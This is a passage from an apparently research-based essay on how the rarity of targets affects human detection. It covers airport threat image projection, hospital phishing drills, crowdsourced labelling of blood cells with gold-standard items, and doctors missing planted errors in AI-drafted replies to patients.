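*The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes* (Paavola and Moore, 2025) came closer to that situation. Participants watched 8 to 20 grey discs that kept fading and reappearing, and had to notice when one stayed faint for longer than usual. The low-prevalence group, for which these events had a probability of 25%, did worse than the group for which it was 75%. Early quitting may be less important in such tasks. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes the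 effect in moving displays to how strongly something must attract attention before people examine it.

Paavola and Moore also borrowed an idea from lifeguard training. A red circle occasionally flashed in the display, and half the participants had to report it. The extra task narrowed the gap between common and rare events, but only because people missed more of the common ones; they did not get better at finding the rare ones. The red circle looked nothing like a disc that stayed faint too long, so this result fits Becker and colleagues' finding that planted targets help people find only similar targets. Responding to an unrelated signal may show that someone is awake, but it also takes attention from the real task.

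### From pictures to documents

Reading resembles visual search in some ways. *Normal blindness* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe, 2022) gives the example of proofreading, where readers overlook clearly visible misspellings because they want to finish and most words contain no typing errors. Searching a program for an exposed password, or an agent's log for a command that deletes files, is similar. The reviewer passes over many harmless lines and would probably recognise the dangerous one if they stopped to look at it.

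Many errors in a brief can't be recognised by sight, as a T can among Ls. A false revenue figure looks just like a true one until the reviewer checks the accounts. The reviewer has to decide how many claims to check against their sources and how large a discrepancy to report. These decisions resemble the two thresholds in visual search, and rarity plausibly affects them too, but the experiments with letters and tools did not test this. An omitted lawsuit is even less like a visual target, because there is nothing on the page to see.

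Some search experiments mix specific and open-ended targets, as reviewing does. Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe had people look for particular objects, such as one specific shoe, and for anything in a category, such as fruit. When the particular objects were much more common, people missed the category targets seven times as often as the particular ones. Recognising a lemon as a fruit takes longer than recognising a familiar shoe, and people learned to move on before they had finished. Wrong totals are easy to plant and quick to confirm, but if they make up most of the planted errors, a reviewer may learn to work too fast to notice a misleading argument.

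People can also miss something while looking straight at it. *Normal blindness* cites an experiment in which radiologists searched lung scans for small white nodules and failed to notice a picture of a gorilla, although nearly all of them had looked at or near it. The gorilla was large and dark, unlike the nodules they were looking for. A reviewer who has learned what planted errors look like could overlook a new kind of failure for the same reason.

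Approving an AI agent's actions one at a time may be the review job most like these experiments. The requests are short and come quickly, and the answer is nearly always yes. A reviewer could easily press "approve" a moment before noticing that a command deletes the wrong folder. Fleck and Mitroff's correction key would then be useful, provided the agent waits a few seconds before it acts.

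## Planted tests at work: airport X-ray screening and phishing drills

Over four years, one European airport showed its security officers nearly 1.2 million images of weapons that were not in the bags they were inspecting. Employers test office workers in a similar way by sending them imitations of the emails that criminals use to steal passwords. Both practices test people at their ordinary jobs for months or years, unlike laboratory experiments in which people search for letters and tools.

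### How an image gets into a bag

Airports test screeners, the officers who inspect X-ray images of luggage, with a technique called threat image projection. While a screener is working, software inserts a stored X-ray of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) put the usual rate at 1% to 4% of bags. The rate was 2.9% at the airport they studied.

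That airport had two types of X-ray machine, each with a library of about 1,000 images showing some 250 objects from four angles. At least 60% of the images in each library showed homemade bombs. The software picks an image and a position at random. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that the software must then match the weapon's colour and brightness to the items that overlap it, and process the weapon and the bag in the same way.

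A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button and learns at once whether the system had projected a fake one. If so, the screener inspects the bag again without the fake. Otherwise, the bag goes for a hand search or an explosives test. This follow-up, which Ann's basic contract lacked, finds real weapons. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) reports that a screener who doesn't react in time sees a message about the missed image.

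Airports score screeners by their hit rate, the share of projected weapons they find. Under European Union rules, many airports give extra training to screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum, and those screeners must pass a test before they return to the X-ray machine. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

A hit rate doesn't measure false alarms. For checked luggage, some systems insert complete stored images of bags, with and without weapons, so airports can count false alarms as well as hits. This doesn't work at a cabin-baggage checkpoint, where the screener can see that the bag on the belt doesn't match the image.

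### Do trained staff miss rare targets?

Laboratory volunteers might miss rare weapons because they lack training or have nothing at stake. In 2013 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published a test of newly trained US airport screeners, who searched five sets of X-rays for guns, knives and bombs. Weapons were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners did better on the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. The screeners had also had the most practice by the fifth set, which may explain some of the carry-over. Becker and colleagues list this study among those in which prevalence affected sensitivity as well as readiness to object.

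The Boston hospital study found the effect in experienced professionals. Karla Evans, Wolfe and Robyn Birdwell slipped 100 breast-screening cases, half of them with cancer, into the clinic's normal work over nine months. Radiologists in the clinic missed 30% of these cancers. When a group of radiologists read the same 100 cases in one session, they missed 12%, as Wolfe reported in Scientific American. Prevalence was the main difference between the two conditions, but people may also concentrate harder in a special session than in a busy clinic.

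In a 2015 internal test by the US Department of Homeland Security, airport security failed to stop 95% of dangerous items, according to Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives 95% as a miss rate for baggage screeners. This more dramatic figure is weaker evidence because a checkpoint can fail in ways other than at the X-ray screen, and the figure does not compare rare weapons with common ones.

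### Does projection raise detection?

Projection makes screeners see weapons far more often. If all 728 screeners in Buser and colleagues' data had worked for the full four years, each would have inspected about 14,000 bags and seen about 410 projected weapons a year. If one bag in 100,000 contained a real weapon, each screener would see a real one about once in seven years. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, an ideal observer needs a likelihood ratio of about 100,000 to raise an alarm without projection, and about 33 with it.

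The US Transportation Security Administration has said that projected threats help its officers "remain focused and attentive" (TSA's *Threat Image Projection*). The public evidence for this is thin. Becker and colleagues cite a study by Catchpole and others in which detection rose at airports that had adopted projection, compared with those that had not. Screeners also found the work more engaging. But airports that adopt a new system may differ from the rest in staff, equipment or training.

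There seems to be no published trial that randomly assigned screeners or checkpoints to work with or without projection. Many countries require projection, which makes it hard to set up a comparison group without it. Becker and colleagues also note that performance data from the system are classified.

An airport could still vary the rate of planted images at random, say between 1% and 4%, and compare how often screeners catch real objects in covert tests. It would need about 290 covert tests at each rate to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share caught from 70% to 80%. Buser and colleagues had nearly 1,200 covert tests from four years, so this trial would take about two years at their airport. Detecting a rise from 75% to 80% would take more than seven years.

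Even if projection works, it may not work for every weapon, just as planted Ts did not help people find Os. If the library holds 250 objects and 2.9% of bags get a projected image, any one object appears in about one bag in 8,600. Players of the phone game Airport Scanner missed most illegal items even when the items appeared much more often than that. Yet screeners typically find 80% to 90% of projected weapons. They may have learned to recognise weapons as a category, or the projected images may be easier to spot.

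### From projected weapons to real ones

In covert tests, the airport recruits people to carry a physical weapon through security in their luggage and records whether the staff catch it. Such a test can also expose a careless hand search, which projection cannot do because a projection test ends when the screener presses the button. But covert tests take far more work. In Buser and colleagues' data, the screeners who faced any covert tests averaged 2.5 each in four years, too few to tell whether a screener's results reflect skill or luck.

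Threat image projection provides usable numbers if screeners' scores are stable. Psychologists measure this stability as reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. In 2005 Hofer and Schwaninger compared screeners' scores on odd and even days. Reliability exceeded 0.7 for checked luggage but reached at most 0.58 for cabin baggage, perhaps because nearly all the cabin screeners had similarly high scores.

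Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the average hit rate was below 90%. They also confirmed that a standard formula predicts how reliability grows. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

By this formula, a reliability of 0.8 takes about 170 images and 0.9 takes about 390. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the individual. At about 410 images a year, a screener's score takes five months to reach a reliability of 0.8 and almost a year to reach 0.9. An airport that sends people for retraining based on one month's score will often pick the wrong people.

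A stable projection score could still measure the wrong skill. Buser and colleagues therefore compared projection scores with covert test results for 474 screeners, and found that the scores predicted who would detect real objects. They cite mixed earlier evidence from a 2017 study by Mitroff and others, which found a correlation of 0.31 between the two measures in one data set and none in another. Each screener takes so few covert tests that chance alone would keep such correlations low.

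This supports using projection to compare screeners, but not treating the hit rate as the share of real weapons an airport catches. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, studied images from an airport where screeners found 88% of projected weapons. Without the images of simple, uncluttered bags, which a terrorist would presumably avoid, the detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower.

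### Learning what a test looks like

Projected weapons sometimes have the kind of giveaway that would defeat Rahman's contract. In the 2022 study, 51 screeners rated 600 projected images from their own airport. They judged 24% to have a visible flaw, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay at an odd angle to everything around it. Another common fault was an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no smuggler would put it. About a third of the images had a flaw, an implausible scene or both. The share was 65% for images of loose items in a tray, but only 8% for images of a bag or suitcase.

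To measure how much these flaws help, the 2025 experiment had 83 other screeners search the 600 images, along with harmless ones. Screeners found weapons at odd angles more often, by an estimated 6.5 percentage points. Weapons that seemed to pass through other objects were no easier to find, possibly because a screener notices that kind of flaw only after finding the weapon. Since the weapon was at an odd angle in about one image in six, removing this flaw would raise the overall miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

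Screeners evidently don't find most projected weapons by looking for obvious flaws. But the ratings covered only flaws that screeners could consciously identify, and Riz à Porta and colleagues acknowledge that subtler ones might affect detection. They recommend projecting more weapons into moderately cluttered bags while still projecting some into trays, because screeners might otherwise stop paying attention to trays.

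Screeners could also memorise the images in the library. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study replaced at least 10% of its images every year. At the rates above, a screener would see a particular image about once in five years and a particular object, from any angle, about once in 15 months, so memory can't explain much of the hit rate. With a library of 50 images, the same screener would see each image about four times a year, and their score might rise only because the images had become familiar.

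A large library can also go stale by leaving out new kinds of weapon. Screeners would continue to score well on the old kinds, and no one could tell from the scores that the new kinds were missing. Covert testers can bring a new kind of weapon as soon as they think of it.

### Phishing drills at a hospital system

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or revealing a password. In a phishing drill, an employer sends staff a harmless imitation, and anyone who clicks the link usually sees a page of advice. Researchers call this embedded training.

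Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed drills at UC San Diego Health, a large Californian hospital system. Between January and October 2023, the hospital system sent 19,789 employees one fake email in each of eight months. It randomly assigned them to five groups. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other groups saw either a page of advice or an interactive quiz, and the content was either general or about the email they had just fallen for. Within each group, employees also received the emails in one of four random orders, so that differences between emails would not be mistaken for differences between groups.

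| What employees saw after clicking | Average click rate over the ten emails | Training sessions completed | Median time on the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error page (control) | 13.8% | – | – |
| General advice | 12.2% | 33% | 7 seconds |
| General quiz | 11.9% | 16% | 0 seconds |
| Advice about that email | 12.0% | 24% | 10 seconds |
| Quiz about that email | 12.1% | 24% | 6 seconds |

Trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, on average. The difference is statistically significant but small, and the four kinds of training had almost identical results. Annual security courses did no better, since employees who had just taken one clicked about as often as those who had taken it a year earlier.

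The times in the table help explain why. Employees closed the page immediately in 37% to 51% of sessions, depending on the kind of training. Employees who completed a quiz had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who saw a quiz but did not complete it. Completing one page of advice made no reliable difference, and the odds of clicking rose by 18.5% with each further page completed.

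Ho and colleagues recognise that people who finish a quiz may simply be more careful. They argue against this explanation because people who finished the advice page did not improve. But finishing a quiz required answering every question, while finishing a page required only pressing a button at the bottom, so the quiz may have selected more strongly for careful people. The rise among people who completed several pages has a similar problem, because only people who click repeatedly can complete several.

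Other controlled trials also found that embedded training does little. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,000 company employees for 15 months, and those who received training clicked more often than those who did not. A later, smaller study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain and others, 2024), found a small benefit from training, but emails that only warned of consequences for failing future drills worked just as well. Ho and colleagues infer that the main benefit comes from reminding people that phishing exists.

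Many favourable results come from laboratory volunteers, who may spend 15 minutes on training, or from studies without a control group. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes a 2013 study in which 976 people reacted unsafely to a fake email one week but not the next. This change may not reflect learning, because most people who click once would not click the next time anyway. At UC San Diego Health, 56% of employees clicked at least once in eight months, but only 26% clicked twice or more.

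The same review includes a more promising result from a 2017 experiment by Jensen and others. Ten days after training, people who had practised mindfulness techniques were less likely to give up their university passwords than people who had learned more rules for recognising phishing.

### What a click measures

The San Diego trial tested only the training. All five groups received fake emails every month, so the trial cannot show whether the emails themselves kept people alert. To find out, researchers would need to send one group no fake emails for most of the year, then give every group the same test.

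Drills may not change what people expect to find in their inboxes. The hospital system has about 23,000 employees and receives about 30 million emails a month, according to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025). A filter blocks half of them, which leaves about 650 per employee. HealthTech estimates that 15,000 malicious emails might still get through, or one in 1,000 of those delivered. One drill per employee in a month raises the share of suspicious emails only to about one in 400. Matching the airport's rate of 2.9% would take about 19 fake emails per person each month, nearly one every working day.

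Drills do provide useful measurements of an organisation. If everyone at UC San Diego Health had been equally likely to click on any given email, about 66% would have clicked at least once in eight months. The actual figure was 56%, not far below, and hundreds of people who had avoided the first seven emails clicked on the eighth. The problem therefore isn't confined to a few careless people, which is a good argument for defences that don't depend on vigilance. Ho and colleagues suggest physical security keys and password managers that fill in a password only on the genuine site.

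Measuring change over time is harder, because click rates depend so much on the email. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. An employer that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in December could report a 94% drop in the click rate even if staff had learned nothing. Airports average out such differences over hundreds of images per screener. An employer that sends one email a month can't do that, so it has to send different emails to randomly chosen groups at the same time, as the hospital system did.

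A click rate is also a poor measure of detection. An employee can pass a phishing drill by doing nothing, so someone who never opened the email counts as a success, whereas a screener gets credit only for pressing the button. Counting reports to the security team would be closer to a hit rate. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun found that some employees report phishing quickly enough to help protect everyone else. But rewarding reports would also produce more false alarms for security staff to sort through.

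### Resentment and habituation

Employees may resent a test their employer designed to fool them, particularly when the fake email is about a change to their holidays. Ho and colleagues cite studies that link drills to stress, lower confidence and fatigue from constant warnings. In other studies they cite, employees said drills kept them vigilant and let them test their knowledge, but these employees had volunteered for interviews and may have been more favourable than their colleagues. UC San Diego Health assured staff that their results would not affect their employment, which probably reduces resentment but removes one reason to take the drills seriously.

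Ho and colleagues checked whether employees tired of the training and found no sign that they did. Employees completed 23% of first sessions and 24% of later ones. This comparison covers only how they treated the training page after they had clicked, so it does not show whether they grew used to the fake emails or learned to recognise the employer's style.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a year-long programme that varied sending times, never sent anyone the same template twice and targeted each person at most ten times, to make drills harder to predict. Such limits may preserve surprise and goodwill, but they leave too few results to judge any individual.

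Airport screeners face planted tests hundreds of times a year, and some find that the tests make the work more engaging. One likely reason is that looking for weapons is their whole job, while hospital staff who get phishing drills read email to get other work done. A screener's test also ends in seconds, and the screener gets credit for passing, whereas an employee hears about a phishing drill only after failing it.

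### Testing a reviewer of briefs

A person whose job is to review AI-written briefs resembles the airport screener more than the hospital employee. At 18 briefs a day and the airport's rate of 2.9%, the reviewer would see a planted error about every other day, or roughly 115 in a working year. If the errors varied in difficulty about as much as projected weapons do, a year of results would be enough to compare reviewers roughly, but not to make a decision about someone's job. One planted error a month would give each reviewer 12 results a year, which could still be informative if the organisation assigned the errors at random and pooled the results across a large staff.

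The airport evidence supports planting errors to compare reviewers, provided that someone occasionally checks the scores against realistic errors of other kinds, as covert testers do for screeners. Laboratory experiments and the test of new screeners also support planting errors to keep reviewers attentive, but no controlled trial has yet tested this in anyone's daily work. The phishing trials give no reason to expect that a page of advice after each missed error would add much.

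## Known answers mixed into medical image labelling

Companies that train AI systems to recognise disease need large numbers of labelled images, and many pay crowds of online workers to label them. To score the workers and give them feedback, the companies mix in gold-standard items, whose answers they already know. As with a weapon projected into an airport X-ray, the worker learns that the item was a test only after answering. But a labelling company can choose how many of these items contain a target, and can easily vary the mix between workers.

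In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) report a randomised field experiment in which they varied the gold-standard images and counted errors on the other images. The experiment therefore directly tests whether planted targets affect the detection of unplanted ones.

### A contest to find cancerous cells

The experiment took place on DiagnosUs, a phone app whose users compete to label medical images. Two of the researchers work for Centaur Labs, which makes the app. Each image showed a white blood cell, and users decided whether it was a blast, an abnormal cell that is often a sign of leukaemia. A companion study, *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), used the same app and task. Of the 85 users in that study whose background was at least partly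 known, 32 were medical students and three were doctors.

In the field experiment, 290 people each labelled at least 200 images. The top 12 in each contest won prizes of $1 to $30, totalling $125. A third of the images were gold-standard items, and users saw the correct answer after each one. The other two-thirds stood in for the images a customer would want labelled. Users received no feedback on these, and only the gold-standard items counted towards the prizes. Epping and colleagues also knew the correct answers for the stand-in images, so they could count the misses.

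The researchers randomly divided the app's users into four groups, which differed in the share of blasts among the gold-standard items (20% or 50%) and in how users answered (yes or no, or a slider to state the probability that the cell was a blast). Blasts made up 20% of the unlabelled images in every group.

The slider groups were scored with a quadratic rule, in which the penalty is proportional to the square of the distance between the stated probability and the truth. Someone who believes that a cell has a 30% chance of being a blast expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 30%, 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.30 for saying 0%. People therefore get the best average score by stating what they believe, although a contest that pays only the top 12 may tempt those who are behind to gamble on extreme answers.

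### Fewer misses, more false alarms

When 20% of the gold-standard items were blasts, individual users missed 35% to 40% of the blasts among the unlabelled images and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of the other cells. When half were blasts, users missed fewer blasts but raised more false alarms, and the two error rates were much closer. This happened with both kinds of answer and when the researchers combined nine people's answers for each image.

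Planted targets therefore helped people find unplanted ones, even though the unplanted ones earned them nothing. But the pattern of errors suggests that users mainly relaxed their criterion and did not become better at recognising blasts. The middle of the ranges above gives an individual sensitivity of about d′ = 1.5, at which a neutral criterion would produce miss and false-alarm rates of about 23% each.

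*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) reports two related experiments that measured sensitivity and criterion separately. They tested 25 novices and 21 medical professionals on similar images. With feedback, both groups adopted a stricter criterion when the prevalence of blast cells fell from 50% to 20%, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The professionals' criterion shifted less than the novices'. Without feedback, neither group's criterion changed reliably.

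### Experienced prevalence and true prevalence

In the balanced groups, blasts made up half of the gold-standard items but only 30% of all the images people saw. Users might have responded to either figure. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) suggests that the images with feedback matter more. On the same app, 803 people judged whether skin lesions were cancerous, in blocks of 80 images. In each block, 20% or 50% of the lesions were cancerous, and people either received feedback or did not.

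People used a stricter criterion in the block after a low-prevalence block with feedback, and a more lenient one after a high-prevalence block with feedback. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next block. The shifts lasted throughout the next block and did not fade noticeably even when people waited a day to start it. As with the laboratory bursts of common targets, people seem to carry what they learned from feedback into work without it.

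The prizes could also explain the blood-cell result. In the yes/no groups, people's rank depended only on their accuracy on gold-standard items. Someone who always answered "no" would have scored 80% when a fifth of those items were blasts, but only 50% when half were. The likelihood ratio at which an ideal observer would flag a cell fell from 4 to 1. Users couldn't tell which images counted, so the best way to win was to apply the lower threshold to every image. Balancing the gold-standard items changed both how often users expected to see blasts and how much the prizes rewarded finding them, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

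An earlier experiment suggests that a balanced mix of answers among the known items can help even when most of the real items have the same answer. Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010), in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, had 255 online workers judge whether products in an online shop matched customers' searches. About 83% of the real items were "not matching". Five groups received training and occasional known items with different mixes of answers.

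Majority votes were 87.7% accurate in the group with the most even mix, where 47% of the known items were "not matching", and 85% accurate in the group whose mix was close to reality. Individual workers were most accurate with the realistic mix, at 79%, but they could have scored 83% by answering "not matching" every time. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone is finding the exceptions. Le and colleagues ran each mix only once, and between 17 and 37 workers per group passed the training, so the difference between the two majority votes could be due to chance.

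### When more reviewers miss more

Labelling companies usually collect several answers per image and take the majority, which often works well. In *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation*, simple voting by app users classified 78.2% of skin lesions correctly, compared with 74.7% for a single dermatologist. Weighting users by their accuracy in training and selecting the best performers added three or four percentage points.

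Voting can fail when targets are rare, however. Epping and colleagues reanalysed data from a 2021 study by Jennifer Trueblood and others, in which undergraduates classified blood cells after being told how common blasts were. At 10% prevalence, the average student missed 51.1% of the blasts, so the chance that a student recognised one was p = 0.489. If three such students vote independently, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

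p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.117 + 0.367 = 0.484.

The majority misses 51.6% of the blasts, slightly more than one student alone. With seven voters, the same reasoning gives 52.4%. The miss rate in the students' data also rose with the number of votes at 10% prevalence. At 25% and 50% prevalence, where students recognised most of the blasts, more votes reduced misses, as usual.

Voting fails here because each voter is more likely than not to miss a blast, which makes a majority even more likely to miss it. Epping and colleagues instead attribute the failure to a bias that pushes everyone's errors in the same direction and so undermines the independence that voting relies on, but they assume independent voters in their own calculation.

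Majority voting also helps less when people make the same errors. If nine people independently miss 35% to 40% of the blasts, a majority vote should miss 17% to 27%. In the field experiment, the crowd that answered yes or no with 20% blasts among the gold-standard items missed 28%, probably because some blasts look harmless to nearly everyone.

A voting rule that required only one flag out of three would lower the group's criterion without changing any student's own. The three students would then miss only 13% of the blasts. But if each student wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless cells, the group would flag 14% of them.

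### Recalibrating stated probabilities

Stated probabilities allow a more precise correction, because a cell that nine people each give a 40% chance of being a blast is clearly more suspicious than one they each give 2%, although a yes/no vote would clear both. Epping and colleagues adjusted each stated probability p to a new value f(p) with the formula

ln[f(p)/(1 − f(p))] = α ln[p/(1 − p)] + β.

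The logarithms convert probabilities to a scale on which 50% is zero. The number α corrects for overconfidence or underconfidence. With α = 0.5 and β = 0, a stated 80% becomes 67% and a stated 20% becomes 33%. The number β corrects for a tendency to answer too high or too low. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, a stated 50% becomes 73%. The gold-standard items supply the right answers needed to estimate both.

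Recalibrating each person's answers separately made individual misses more common. In the group with 20% blasts among the gold-standard items, the miss rate rose to 58%, while false alarms fell to about 3%. This follows from the low prevalence. At 20% prevalence, an ideal observer with d′ = 1.5 who minimizes total errors misses about 57% of blasts and flags about 5% of other cells. Recalibration replaced overestimates of the chance of a blast with realistic probabilities, which seldom exceed 50% when the evidence is weak and only one cell in five is a blast.

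The researchers then averaged nine people's adjusted probabilities. These averages were too cautious, because nine people who each moderately suspect a blast provide stronger evidence together than any one of them does alone. About 75% of the cells with an average between 29% and 43% were blasts. So the researchers applied the formula again, this time to the averages, with new values of α and β estimated from the crowd's answers to the gold-standard items.

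The following results are for unlabelled images in the groups with 20% blasts among the gold-standard items:

| Source of the label | Blasts missed | Other cells flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One person, before recalibration | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, recalibrated | 58% | about 3% |
| Nine people, yes/no answers | 28% | 3% or less |
| Nine people, stated probabilities | between 9% and 28% | 3% or less |
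| Nine people, recalibrated individually | about 55% | 3% or less |
| Nine people, recalibrated individually and as a crowd | about 9% | about 3% |

There were 150 blasts and 600 other cells among the unlabelled images. The yes/no vote missed about 42 blasts, and the fully recalibrated labels missed about 14, with about 18 false alarms. (The 600 images came from only 150 harmless cells, each shown in four orientations.)

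The second recalibration cannot make the crowd better at telling blasts from other cells. As long as α is positive, the formula never changes which of two cells looks more suspicious. It changes only the average at which a cell counts as a blast, from 50% to

1/(1 + e^(β/α)).

With α = 2 and β = 1, for example, that threshold is 38%. Moving it helped so much because nine people's combined opinions already ranked the cells well, and many blasts lay just below 50%. Balanced feedback also moves a criterion, but it does so for individuals, who have much less evidence.

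The correction depends on knowing how common targets are in the real images. If half the gold-standard items are blasts, the fitted formula gives probabilities that suit that mix. A cell it rates as 50% likely to be a blast has only a 20% chance when blasts make up a fifth of the images. A company that balances its gold-standard items should therefore subtract ln 4, or about 1.4, from β before using the formula on real work at 20% prevalence.

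Recalibration also helped in the companion study, where half of the images were blasts. It raised the crowd's accuracy from 88.3% to 96.7% when the researchers used every available answer, about 50 per image, but individual accuracy hardly changed. Epping and colleagues argue that the crowd improved because the formula pulled overconfident people's answers towards 50%, which reduced their influence on the average. About ten known answers per person provided most of the benefit.

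Misses in the labels carry over to AI systems trained on them. An image-recognition model trained on the yes/no labels from the 20% group missed 24% of the blasts in new images, slightly below the miss rate in the labels. Of the models trained on labels from the 20% groups, the one trained on fully recalibrated labels missed the fewest blasts.

### From one in five to one in 10,000

Whether balanced feedback is worthwhile depends on prevalence, and 20% is far from rare. Suppose the feedback moves people with d′ = 1.5 from the error rates in the 20% groups to a neutral criterion. Among 1,000 images with 200 blasts, each person would find about 29 more blasts and raise about 84 more false alarms, or about three for each extra blast. If only one image in 10,000 contained a blast, the same change would raise more than 7,000 false alarms for each extra blast found.

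Pooling opinions is more promising when targets are that rare, because it improves the evidence as well as the criterion. But collecting nine answers per item is practical only when each answer takes little time. Nine reviewers who each spent 27 minutes on a financial brief would need about four hours in total.

The planted and real blasts also came from the same collection of images, so the experiment tested the easiest kind of transfer. It doesn't show whether feedback on wrong totals would help a reviewer notice a missing lawsuit. The tests weren't secret either, since users learned after each answer whether the image had been a gold-standard item. An employer who plants errors and never mentions them might not get the same shift, because blocks without feedback had little effect in Wolfe's experiment.

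Epping and colleagues recommend two separate sets of known items. One is used to give feedback and contains enough targets to counteract the bias. The other is used to measure performance and contains targets as often as the real work does. The second set is impractical for briefs with one error in 10,000, because a reviewer could work for years before reaching the first error. The employer would have to plant errors more often than they occur naturally, and withhold feedback on them so that reviewers do not learn from the measurement to expect more errors.

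## Doctors checking AI-drafted replies to patients

Checking a reply to a patient takes reading, medical knowledge and sometimes a look at the patient's record, whereas judging whether a cell looks abnormal takes seconds. Primary-care doctors receive almost 50 electronic messages a day from patients, and more than 100 health systems use generative AI to help answer them. The software drafts a reply, and a doctor is supposed to correct it before sending.

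### Four flawed drafts among 18

In 2025 Joshua Biro and colleagues published a simulation of this work in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*. Twenty primary-care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area each reviewed 18 AI-generated drafts. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Biro and Ratwani, in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, describe:

- a typing error, in the name of a medication
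- out-of-date advice about vaccination
- a reply that misstated how urgent a possible blood clot was
- a reply that overlooked possible diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, in a child and suggested a stomach bug.

Of the 20 doctors, 13 to 15 missed each of the four errors, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). The average doctor missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts. One doctor caught all four errors, and the other 19 caught just over one each on average.

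Many of the doctors who missed an error had edited the draft that contained it. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 35% to 45% of doctors sent the flawed drafts unedited. Since 65% to 75% missed each error, 20% to 40% of the doctors must have edited a flawed draft without correcting the error.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites the simulation as evidence that doctors catch omissions about as often as factual errors, "about a quarter to a third of each". (AI judges, by contrast, are much worse at omissions.) That range fits the published counts, in which doctors caught each error 25% to 35% of the time. But there were only two errors of each kind, so the catch rate for each kind rests on 40 judgments. The difference between the two rates has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way,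 so it could be substantial.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that in the survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy, 75% called them safe to use and 70% called them accurate. These opinions had some basis, because 14 of the 18 drafts contained no planted errors, but most of the doctors who held them had just sent several dangerous or misleading replies.

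The study has no comparison group of doctors who wrote their own replies, so it cannot show how many would have overlooked the ketoacidosis without a misleading draft. It also can't separate low sensitivity from a strict criterion, because edits to sound drafts may only change the tone and so can't be counted as false alarms. Finally, the planted errors may not be typical of language models, which seem unlikely to misspell a drug name, for instance.

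### One flawed draft in five

In this simulation, four of the 18 drafts (22%) contained errors, which is more than seven times the rate of projected weapons at the European airport.

It is less clear whether 22% is also far above the error rate in practice. There seems to be no published error rate per draft for the message tools doctors use. The nearest figures come from AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the notes. Fox and colleagues report that 31% of 565 notes from three commercial scribes contained at least one verified failure. The share falls to 25% if we exclude invented identity details and dates, which a real patient record would have filled in. In a small simulation that Biro and Ratwani describe, 31 of 44 scribe notes contained errors. A note covers a whole consultation, so it has more room for mistakes than a short reply, and many of these failures may have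 been less serious than a missed emergency. Still, current medical software may err often enough that 22% is not wildly unrealistic.

Roughly one draft in five was wrong in the study, so it doesn't show what doctors would do with a tool that made a serious mistake once in 1,000 drafts. Laboratory searches for rare targets suggest they would miss a larger share of the errors. An ideal observer who weighed misses and false alarms equally and missed two-thirds of errors when 22% of drafts contained one would miss practically all of them at 1%. Doctors' miss rate would probably rise less than that, because a missed emergency is much worse than a needless edit and doctors seldom get the constant feedback that strengthens the effect.

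Total harm could fall even if doctors missed a larger share of errors, as long as the drafts contained fewer of them. When 22% of drafts contain an error and doctors miss two-thirds of those, about 15 in every 100 drafts go out with an error. If only 1% contained an error and doctors missed 90% of those, fewer than one in 100 would. Better software would still protect patients, but the doctor's review would add less and less protection.

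### Complacency and bias

Biro and colleagues suggest the doctors may have relaxed because most of the drafts were fine. Researchers call this automation complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated system less closely as it becomes more reliable. A related failure is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. A complacent doctor skims the message and misses the child's symptoms, while a biased doctor reads the symptoms and thinks of ketoacidosis, but drops the idea because the draft suggests a stomach bug.

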